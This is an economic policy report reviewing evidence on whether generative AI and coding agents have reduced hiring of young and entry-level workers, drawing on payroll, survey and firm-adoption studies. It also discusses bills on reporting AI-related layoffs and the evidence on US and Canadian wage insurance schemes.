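**Trends before ChatGPT.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office workers could keep their jobs and work from home. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned the two groups to roughly their pre-pandemic positions by November 2022, so the further 17-point fall since then can't be a return to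 pre-pandemic levels.

That counters the claim that the whole decline is a pandemic correction. But exposed jobs were already falling behind other jobs when ChatGPT appeared, so an earlier cause that continued, such as a lasting change in how firms staff their offices, might still explain the decline.

**Education.** Adjusting for education weakens the finding most. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers have a college degree, so the effects of exposure and education are hard to separate. If a high share of graduates indicates that an occupation relies on the kind of textbook knowledge that AI reproduces well, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. But graduates may have been hurt by something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the unadjusted estimate attributes too much of the decline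 to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat their two main estimates, about 18 and 9 points, as the ends of a range. Employment of young workers also fell in exposed occupations that employ few graduates, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical employers and employ more people in exposed occupations. The economists compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points at ADP's clients. The gap in the survey was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

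The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where young workers' employment in exposed jobs lagged behind that in less-exposed jobs at ADP's clients but grew 24.5 points faster in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explains part of the disagreement. Young people may also have found jobs with employers outside the ADP sample, such as new firms. The 19 percent figure therefore describes ADP's clients well but is a poor estimate for the whole country.

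### Testing the finding on public data

The *Quarterly Workforce Indicators* (QWI) are US government statistics on hiring, departures and employment, built from employers' administrative records. They offer a broader test because they cover nearly all private employment. But they classify workers by industry, not occupation, so an accountant at a hospital counts as a health care worker.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, sorts combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, statistically adjusted employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. In less-exposed industries it stayed stable. A drop in hiring caused most of the decline, and the association with exposure appears in most sectors. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against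 the number of young workers employed, which had shrunk.

Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing fits the AI explanation, but it also raises a doubt, because few employers could have reorganized their work around a new chatbot that quickly. Some may have held back on hiring in anticipation, however. Tucker also found signs that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment.

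Meng and Chen used both the QWI and the CPS, in a paper they revised in November 2026. They calculated a *triple difference*, which works as follows. Take young workers and compare employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs. Do the same for older workers, and subtract the second comparison from the first. Then see how the result changes over time. If an industry shrinks and takes young and old workers down in the same proportion, the subtraction largely cancels the effect. With *ln* for the natural logarithm of employment in each group, the formula is:

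R = [ln(young, exposed) − ln(young, other)] − [ln(older, exposed) − ln(older, other)]

The triple difference is the change in R from a base period before ChatGPT to a recent period. A negative number means that young workers lost ground in exposed jobs compared with older workers, but not necessarily that any jobs disappeared.

The table breaks the results into their parts. In the QWI, "young" means ages 22 to 24 and "older" means 35 to 44, and the recent column compares the year ending in September 2022 with the last quarter of 2025. In the CPS, "young" means 22 to 25 and "older" means 30 to 49, and the column compares January–October 2022 with July 2025–September 2026. In both, the exposed jobs are the top fifth by AI exposure. Rounding causes differences of 0.001.

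| Change in log employment | QWI, 2001 recession and after | QWI, 2008–09 recession and after | QWI, recent | CPS, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 | 0.002 |
| Young, other jobs | 0.062 | −0.090 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Older, exposed jobs | −0.068 | −0.077 | 0.023 | 0.086 |
| Older, other jobs | −0.065 | −0.101 | 0.069 | 0.036 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 | −0.127 |

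In the recent QWI data, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by 0.225 log points relative to other industries, compared with 0.047 for older workers. The difference of 0.178 log points means that young workers' employment in exposed industries fell about 16 percent relative to older workers', once changes in other industries are taken into account. This broadly supports the ADP finding with records that don't depend on one payroll company's clients.

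The CPS result of −0.127 corresponds to a relative decline of about 12 percent, but the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. The relative decline arose because young people's employment grew in other occupations and older workers' employment grew in the exposed ones. Meng and Chen found this decline only from July 2025 and almost no change before then, but the survey has so few young workers in each occupation that they could easily have missed an earlier change of less than about 0.11.

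The CPS result also depends heavily on the method. The −0.127 comes from national totals, in which large occupations count for more than small ones. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the estimate shrank to −0.020, with a margin of error that includes zero. With equal weights, the QWI estimate for the same states was still strongly negative, at −0.202. Equal weights suit the CPS poorly because many combinations contain only a few respondents, and those in which the survey found no young workers drop out. Even so, the CPS result is weak confirmation because it nearly disappears under a reasonable alternative method.

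### Similar declines after earlier recessions

The historical columns show that young workers lost almost as much ground in the same industries after the 2001 recession as they have recently, and slightly more after the 2008–09 recession. Generative AI did not exist then, so other causes can evidently make these industries stop hiring young people, and the recent decline alone does not show that AI is responsible.

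In both earlier episodes, however, older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell. This time it rose slightly, though the rise is within the margin of error. The recent decline is also far outside the usual range for periods without a recession. In 95 percent of such periods between 2004 and 2019, the triple difference lay between −0.084 and 0.083. Young workers in exposed industries have seen a decline like that of a recession, while older colleagues kept their jobs. That fits the argument that AI replaces what beginners know, but it also fits an unusually long freeze in hiring.

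Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure labels among industries at random to see how often chance alone would produce a number this large. This almost never happened when they shuffled labels across the whole economy, but it happened about 12 percent of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect problems in a few sectors more than AI exposure, although Tucker's finding that the association appears in most sectors is evidence against that.

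Their data also make it less clear that weaker hiring explains young workers' relative decline in employment. Many jobs start and end within a single quarter. Weaker hiring explains more of the decline than departures do if one leaves those jobs out, as Tucker did, but departures explain most of it if one counts every hire and departure. The net change in employment is the same either way. Neither method shows whether employers stopped recruiting, left vacancies unfilled or let recent hires go. Studies of individual firms that adopt AI could better show which happened.

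### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Their unemployment would rise if AI were reducing entry-level hiring. But *Class of 2026*, a report from EPI, a think tank that studies workers' conditions, points out that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The report concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market.

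*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the months when a new class enters the job market. It uses Current Population Survey data on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so a fair comparison must be with earlier summers.

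Fairlie and Wu found that graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in summer 2026 compared with previous summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. They also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not searching for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work, so remote work remains a possible rival explanation.

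This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, the year Fairlie and Wu thought AI use might first be widespread enough to have a detectable effect. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because they compared 2026 with the previous four years, and part of a gradual effect would already be in that baseline. In the ADP records, the gap was already widening during those years.

The unemployment rate also doesn't show what kind of work people find. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a store counts as employed. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

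### Why weak entry has not raised overall unemployment

Studies of the whole labor market continue to find little sign that AI has affected employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has tracked the share of workers in each occupation since ChatGPT's release. Its researchers introduced the series in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, where they explained that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations at greatest risk. In its analysis of October 14, 2026, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that shifts in these shares had followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

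This doesn't contradict the ADP study, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in exposed jobs. An 11 percent fall in those jobs is at most 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6 percent of all employment in the sample. Even if none of the affected workers had found other work and all had kept looking, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.6 points. In fact, growth in less-exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. A change this small can easily go unnoticed in a measure that covers workers of all ages.

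A hiring slowdown also affects unemployment differently from layoffs. People who lose a job and look for another are counted as unemployed at once, but students who stay in school or delay their job search instead of going straight into work are not. Economists at the Dallas Fed found that employment among young people in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved directly from outside the labor force into a job. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work played smaller parts.

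Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because job searches are taking longer. But Meng and Chen compared young workers with those in their prime working years and found almost no relative rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. Studies of this kind miss people looking for their first job, because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job.

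The slowdown in hiring extends beyond AI-exposed work. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) studied why people have been leaving unemployment more slowly since mid-2023. The rate of leaving unemployment fell most among people with steady work histories in highly exposed occupations, and they see AI as the likely reason. But this group is a small part of the unemployed, and it contributed at most about a third of the total decline up to March 2026. People in less-exposed occupations contributed about half. The one-third figure also includes any slowdown that exposed workers shared with everyone else. Help that goes only to people in AI-exposed jobs would therefore not address most of the slowdown.

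## What employers that use AI have done to hiring and staffing

Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not gives better evidence of AI's effect on jobs than exposure scores do, because the scores do not show which employers use AI. If AI is hurting accountants and programmers, they should fare worse at the firms that have adopted it, whereas a general slump in office work should hurt them about equally at both kinds of firm.

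Most such studies use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release, junior employment falls 5 percent at firms that adopted AI and rises 4 percent at other firms. The estimated effect of adoption is the difference between these changes, a drop of 9 percentage points. But the two groups might have diverged even without AI.

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways that can bias comparisons of their hiring and staffing. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that American adopters had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and were almost four times as likely to be in the information industry. If technology firms overhired during the pandemic and then cut back, some of those cuts would be wrongly attributed to AI. Comparisons could also understate the jobs AI removes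 if firms that are already growing are more likely to adopt it, because their growth would offset those losses.

Researchers also struggle to find out which firms have adopted AI. Many look for job ads that mention it, so they miss firms where employees just use a chatbot. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that in Denmark, about 40 percent of workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work even where their employer did nothing to promote it. Counting such firms as non-adopters makes adopters and non-adopters look more alike, which shrinks the estimated effect of adoption.

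A firm that adopts AI can also affect its rivals. If it takes customers from a competitor that then lays people off, the comparison shows the adopter growing even if total employment has fallen. The comparison measures how adopters fared relative to other firms and omits any effect AI had on both, a gap economists call the *missing intercept*. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found firms replacing labor with AI, but for a similar reason it warns against concluding that the whole economy needs fewer workers, because demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems could grow faster than AI replaces other workers.

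### Junior jobs at American adopters

Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles and job ads to follow 281,111 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least once for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 adopters made up less than 4 percent of the sample but 16 percent of its employment.

Junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015. Comparing junior and senior workers within the same firm also showed a decline of roughly 9 percent in junior employment. This comparison cancels out anything that affects the whole firm, such as a lost contract. The decline came from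 slower hiring. Junior workers at adopters became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, relative to junior workers elsewhere.

The timing raises the same doubt as in Tucker's government data. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, but most adopters posted their first ad for an AI specialist later, at a rate of about 400 firms a month through 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected to automate, since not hiring someone is cheaper than a later layoff. They can't test this directly, and firms that later adopted AI may have had some other reason to cut back. A second analysis, which measures time from each firm's first such ad, gives less reason for doubt. It shows no significant difference in the eight quarters before the ad and a decline of 8 percent in the eight quarters after.

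Even if AI caused the whole decline at these firms, they employ too few juniors to explain what has happened to young workers nationally. The study's averages imply that adopters employ a little over a fifth of the juniors in highly exposed occupations. If junior jobs in those occupations fell by 9 percent at adopters and nowhere else, the total would fall by about 2 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative shortfall of 19 percent in young workers' employment in ADP's payroll records. The rest of that shortfall must come from causes other than AI, from firms that use AI without advertising for specialists, or from firms that are hiring less because they expect to use AI.

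### A natural experiment with a coding assistant

The best causal evidence comes from data on software purchases. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 percent of US programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, when it launched GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for large companies in January 2023. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so the study had records of which firms bought Copilot, but Microsoft also has an interest in the findings.

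Large firms review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule. Adding a product is easiest during a review, when the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. The firms set these schedules before Copilot existed, so the review dates led some of them to adopt it earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, which is close to assigning early adoption at random.

One year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The reviews changed the decision to adopt at only about a fifth of firms, so the effect on those firms must be larger than this average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut technical hiring at those firms by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Review dates had no effect on hiring before Copilot's launch,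 or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals, which makes it less likely that the budget cycle caused the drop.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, even though AI assistance may help beginners most. Firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before, but the people they chose had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate.

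Adoption did not increase departures or layoffs, and the total number of technical workers did not change detectably in the first year. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is small for a firm with 8,000 employees, and the people these firms did not hire may have found work at smaller employers. The estimate covers one product from 2023 to mid-2025, when coding assistants mostly suggested code and answered questions, and agents could have a different effect.

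Raymond and Dillon also help explain why other studies disagree. Firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more people before its launch, so a simple comparison with non-adopters can make AI look harmless or even good for employment. Comparisons between occupations can exaggerate AI's harm, because hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot. Their monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to a slump in technical occupations.

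### Denmark and 41 countries

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and jobs. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, law, marketing and teaching. The survey asked what their employers had done about chatbots, so the researchers did not have to infer this from job ads.

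Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. The early-career share of employment, which was about 8 percent, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than a third of a point on this share. Because about 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, even an effect that large would explain only about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the fall. Total hours and pay did not change measurably either.

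A third of a point out of 8 is about 4 percent of early-career jobs, well below the 9 percent decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found among juniors. Part of the difference may come from how the studies define adoption, since encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than recruiting someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. This can't fully explain the gap, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even where employers also supplied their own chatbots and training. But their estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so they could have missed a drop in junior programming jobs. Their records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

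In the Danish surveys, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. An employer that uses AI to get more done has less reason to cut staff.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a study of 41 countries, found that juniors' share of the workforce fell at the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, compared with similar affiliates. This was mainly because senior employment grew, so the number of juniors did not necessarily fall. For example, if a firm with 50 juniors and 50 seniors adds 10 seniors, the junior share drops from 50 to 45 percent with no loss of junior jobs. The study also found tentative signs of modest growth in total employment. It inferred AI adoption from job ads. Studying foreign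 affiliates makes the comparison cleaner because a parent company's decision to use AI is less likely to reflect the local job market of a subsidiary abroad.

The American studies found that firms hired fewer beginners than they otherwise would have. The international study found that firms added experienced people while the number of beginners stayed fairly stable. The second pattern limits young people's prospects much less, so it matters a great deal to graduates looking for work which one is typical.

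### AI agents and job postings

Agents have spread so recently that few studies cover them. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used share prices to work out which firms agents affect. Their data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They measured use in *tokens*, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and counted tokens as agent use when the model ended its response by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or query a database.

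They then estimated an equation for each firm over 26 weeks:

firm's weekly return = a + b × growth in agent use + c × market return + error

The interest rate on safe assets is subtracted from both returns. The number *b* is the firm's exposure to agents. It is high if, in weeks when agent use grows quickly, the firm's shares tend to do better than the market's movements would predict. The idea is that investors collectively know things about a firm's prospects that don't appear in a list of its occupations.

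The researchers matched these scores to 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed companies. When exposure was one standard deviation higher, postings grew 2.11 percent less over the next six months and 3.20 percent less over the next nine.

Share prices may reflect a firm's existing hiring plans, so the economists also studied Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025. The release made Anthropic's coding agent much better at long tasks. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5 percent that month to 76.8 percent a year later. Before the release, firms with high and low exposure did not differ significantly in posting growth. Over the six months after it, postings grew 4.73 percent less for each standard deviation of exposure measured just before the release.

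The table shows the six-month result by kind of job. Each figure is the difference in posting growth, in percent, for a firm whose exposure is one standard deviation higher.

| Job postings | Difference | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.5 | All other titles | −5.1 |
| At least 6 years' experience | −0.4 | 0–5 years | −5.2 |
| Junior titles | −3.5 | All other titles | −4.6 |
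| 0–1 year of experience | −3.1 | At least 2 years | −4.5 |

The figures for senior titles and for six or more years of experience do not differ significantly from zero. But mid-level jobs declined too, and the decline was no steeper for junior titles than for the rest, so this does not repeat the pattern of losses concentrated in entry-level jobs.

Some of the results fit poorly with the idea that AI agents are taking over tasks. Postings for production, transportation and warehouse jobs fell about as much as those for sales and office jobs, even though software agents can't do physical work such as driving a truck. The estimate for technology and telecom companies was close to zero, and standard occupational exposure scores did not predict which postings would decline. Highly exposed firms may be hiring fewer staff of all kinds to pay for AI, or the exposure score may partly reflect some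 other trait that hurt them after September 2025. Borri and colleagues found that firms with higher exposure were more likely to mention AI agents in later financial filings. This shows that the score has some connection with agents, but not that agents did the work these firms would otherwise have hired people to do.

Job postings can also fall without any fall in employment. A firm with 1,000 employees that loses 15 percent of them a year must fill 150 vacancies to stay the same size. If only 12 percent leave, it needs to fill 120, so its postings drop by a fifth while its employment stays the same. This may be happening, because American workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022. Firms can also fill vacancies by promoting people or hiring through personal contacts, and they can advertise jobs they never fill. A 4.73 percent shortfall in posting growth therefore doesn't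 mean that 4.73 percent of jobs have gone. Listed companies also account for only part of the labor market.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

A layoff announcement that cites AI is less direct evidence than it looks, because the employer chooses which reason to give and most layoffs have several. Suppose a company's sales fall just as it installs a customer service chatbot, and it lays off 500 people. To say how many lost their jobs to AI, the company would have to know how many it would have laid off without the chatbot. Neither the company nor an economist can observe that number, and the company has less reason to estimate it.

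An employer may also prefer one explanation for its layoffs. A chief executive who blames AI can present a cut as progress, whereas blaming weak sales or past overhiring would look like admitting failure. Some companies cut staff to pay for AI investment. They can truthfully call these layoffs AI-related, but this report does not count them as displacement because AI has not taken over the work. Other employers have reason not to mention AI, such as avoiding public anger or keeping the cooperation of employees who are helping to install it. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger, so a count based on announcements could overstate or understate the number of layoffs caused by AI.

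Employers' stated intentions have also been a poor guide to staffing. In an April 2024 survey cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, 78 percent of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But at firms that adopted AI, recorded separations of junior workers fell relative to other firms.

### Bills that would make employers report

Members of Congress have proposed requiring employers to report layoffs related to AI, rather than relying on voluntary announcements. The main proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the research institute GovAI, counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 to measure or address AI's effects on work, some of which deal mainly with training. GovAI calls it an open question whether layoffs can be reliably attributed to AI.

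Unlike press releases, legally required reports on AI layoffs would cover employers that now say nothing, and a common definition would make the reports easier to compare. But employers still wouldn't know what they would have done without AI. A reporting requirement could also give them more reason to hide AI's role, especially if Congress later taxed or penalized companies based on their reports. Reported AI layoffs could then fall even as AI displaced more workers.

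The studies of adopters point to a bigger problem with counting layoffs, which is that the count misses reduced hiring. A typical firm that bought Copilot because of a contract review hired 16 fewer technical workers a quarter and let no more people go than before, so it could truthfully report zero AI layoffs. Asking employers about positions they chose not to fill would capture part of the effect, but that question is even harder to answer than one about layoffs, because no particular person has lost a job and the employer may never have planned the position.

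Layoff reports could become more useful if AI agents take over more work. A firm that cuts staff by hiring less can shrink only as fast as people leave. If 10 percent of a department's staff leave each year and the firm wants to cut the department by 30 percent within a year, it has to lay people off. A rise in layoffs at firms that use agents heavily would then be an important warning, whatever reason the firms gave.

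Congress could therefore ask employers which AI systems they use, since when and for which work, along with their hires and departures by occupation and seniority, rather than asking them to guess why their staffing changed. Researchers could then make the comparisons themselves, as Raymond and Dillon did with GitHub's sales records. The research summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* recommends that statistical agencies combine surveys and administrative data in a similar way. Employers would have to file more detailed reports, and many don't know which AI tools their staff use. But it would be harder for them to choose a convenient explanation, and the data would cover reduced hiring as well as layoffs.

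## Wage insurance for workers who lose their jobs

Wage insurance is a temporary payment to people who lose a job and take a new one that pays less. It covers part of the difference between the two wages. Unemployment insurance pays people while they look for work and generally stops when they find it, so it does not help with a pay cut that lasts for years.

Losing a job can greatly reduce a worker's earnings. The main US study, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), followed workers aged 47 to 53 who had lost their jobs. Four years later, about 60 percent of them had a job, and the group as a whole, including those without jobs, earned slightly more than half of what it had earned before.

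People can't buy wage insurance privately on a large scale, because those who expect to lose their jobs would be the most likely to buy it, and insurers would have trouble telling them apart from other customers. Any broad scheme therefore has to come from the government.

### Why payments start only with a new job

The basic formula is:

yearly payment = replacement rate × (old wage − new wage)

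If wage insurance replaces 50 percent of lost wages, someone who used to earn $60,000 and takes a job at $44,000 receives half of the $16,000 difference. That $8,000 brings the worker's total to $52,000 a year. Because the worker gets the payment only after taking a job, they have a reason to search harder and to accept an offer that would otherwise look too low.

The same formula gives the worker less reason to hold out for better pay. If the worker could find a job at $48,000 by searching longer, the payment would fall to $6,000 and total income would be $54,000. The better job pays $4,000 more, but the worker gains only $2,000 while the payments last. After the payments end, the better job would leave the worker the full $4,000 ahead, but by then the worker may have settled into a job that makes poor use of their skills.

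However, employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time. In Hyman and colleagues' data, people who went back to work after one quarter recovered a much larger share of their old pay than people who took two quarters. A worker who accepts a job early may therefore earn at least as much as one who waits. Theory can't determine which effect is larger.

### The rules of the American scheme

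The United States ran a wage insurance scheme as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal program for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. TAA mainly offered retraining and up to three years of extended unemployment benefits, which workers could keep only if they trained. In 2002, Congress added a wage insurance pilot as an alternative for older workers, with no training requirement, and made it permanent in 2009.

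To qualify, a worker had to be at least 50 when starting the new job and earn no more than $50,000 a year in it. The scheme paid up to half of the wage difference for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. From 2009 to 2011, the limits were $12,000 in payments and $55,000 in new earnings. The two years began when the worker found a job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first, so workers still searching after their benefits ran out had less than two years of payments available.

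The cap makes a large difference for the worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $44,000. The table assumes that the two years start with the new job.

| | New wage | Payment without a cap | Total income | Payment with the $10,000 cap | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $44,000 | $8,000 | $52,000 | $8,000 | $52,000 |
| Year 2 | $44,000 | $8,000 | $52,000 | $2,000 | $46,000 |
| Year 3 | $44,000 | none | $44,000 | none | $44,000 |

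With the $10,000 cap, the worker's payments run out after 15 months. The worker loses $32,000 in wages over two years, and the scheme replaces 31 percent of that instead of 50. At a 50 percent rate, two years of payments equal one year's wage loss, so the cap affects anyone who takes a pay cut of more than $10,000 a year and draws payments for the full two years. About 85 percent of recipients never reached the cap.

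The earnings limit can give workers a reason to choose a lower-paying job. The same worker would receive $55,000 in total from a job paying $50,000, but only $54,000 from a job paying $54,000, because the second job is over the limit. Hyman and colleagues looked for a cluster of people earning just under the limit and found none, so few workers seem to have taken lower-paying jobs to stay under it.

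The scheme stayed small. Just over 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. In one survey, only 53 percent of workers eligible for TAA knew that it offered wage insurance. TAA ended in 2022, so workers who lose their jobs today can't enter it.

### What changed at age 50

Comparing people who received the payments with people who didn't would be misleading. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, explains that the two groups may differ in other ways. Workers receive payments only if they find a new job that pays less than their old one. Someone who searched harder because of the scheme and found a job that paid more than their old one would count as a non-recipient.

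Hyman and colleagues instead compared workers on either side of the age limit of 50. Workers of 49 and 50 who were laid off from the same plant were probably much alike, but only the older ones could get wage insurance right away. A jump in employment at exactly 50 would suggest that wage insurance raised employment. They linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau records on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. They left out most people just under 50, because those workers could qualify on their next birthday.

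Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and complicates the comparison. To remove that effect, the economists studied workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but had no access to wage insurance.

Two years after the layoffs, employment among workers with approved petitions was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it. Among workers with denied petitions, it was 7.7 points lower just above age 50. The difference of 16.5 points is the estimated effect of being eligible for wage insurance.

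Over the first two years, eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect faded to almost nothing by the end of the fourth year, because ineligible workers caught up. Eligible workers found a job about three months sooner, but were no more likely to find one eventually. Over four years they earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of 27 percent over the $68,630 average for workers just too young for the scheme.

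Wage insurance does not seem to have led workers into poorly matched jobs. Eligible workers' starting pay in the new job was no lower, and they did not change employers more often afterward. They also did not move into new industries more often, which supporters had hoped wage insurance would encourage. Younger workers might respond differently, since they have more years than a 50-year-old to benefit from learning a new industry.

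Nearly half of the 16.5 points comes from the drop in employment among workers with denied petitions. The estimate is right only if workers with approved petitions would have had the same drop without wage insurance. A further test at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change, supports this assumption. Employment among workers with approved petitions fell at that age by about as much as it had fallen at 50 among those with denied petitions. Even without adding the drop among denied workers, the 8.8-point jump would be a substantial effect.

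The main results also come from the half of approved petitions where the economists expected the most people to use wage insurance. When they included more or fewer petitions, the four-year earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

Some of the early gap may also arise because older workers could skip training. Workers under 50 had to train to keep their extended benefits, and people in training are often not working. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied Virginia records in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* and concluded that wage insurance and TAA training may lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run.

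### Whether the scheme paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance saved the government $10,818 per eligible worker over four years, before costs. Slightly more than half came from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes on higher earnings. The costs were about $2,970 in wage insurance payments, which is the average payment multiplied by the share of workers who knew about the scheme, and $149 in administration. The net saving was about $7,700 per eligible worker.

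Wage insurance is unusual among social programs because it has no net cost to the government. Economists often divide what a program is worth to the people it helps by its net cost, but wage insurance has no net cost to divide by. Studies of US unemployment insurance generally put this ratio between 0.4 and 1, and an earlier study of TAA's training put it at 2.7.

Wage insurance for workers displaced by AI might not save as much. TAA's unemployment benefits could last for years, so the government saved a lot when someone returned to work a few months sooner. Ordinary benefits end after 26 weeks in most states, so those states would save nothing on benefits if a person returned to work after 12 months instead of 15. The extra taxes alone, at a little under half of $10,818, would still exceed the cost of about $3,100.

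The scheme's small size is a more serious problem. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know who was eligible. If millions were eligible, some would take jobs that other people would have filled, and the government would gain little from the switch. Employers could also offer lower wages, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. Hyman and colleagues say their calculation does not cover a scheme of that size.

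### Why a Canadian trial found less

Canada tested the idea in a randomized trial, the Earnings Supplement Project, in 1995 and 1996. The trial enrolled 8,144 people who had lost their jobs and offered wage insurance to a randomly chosen half. Voyer (2010), who headed the research organization that ran the trial, describes the results in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*.

| | US scheme | Canadian trial |
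|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Age 50 or over, lost a job to trade | At least three years of continuous employment |
| Share of the wage difference | Up to 50% | 75% |
| Payment limit | $10,000 in total | 250 Canadian dollars a week |
| Deadline for finding a job | None | 26 weeks |
| Effect on employment | 8 to 17 points higher over two years | Full-time work 4.4 points higher within six months |
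| Effect on earnings | 27% higher over four years | 4.6% lower after 15 months |
| Effect on the public budget | Net saving | Net cost of 1,340 Canadian dollars per person in 15 months |

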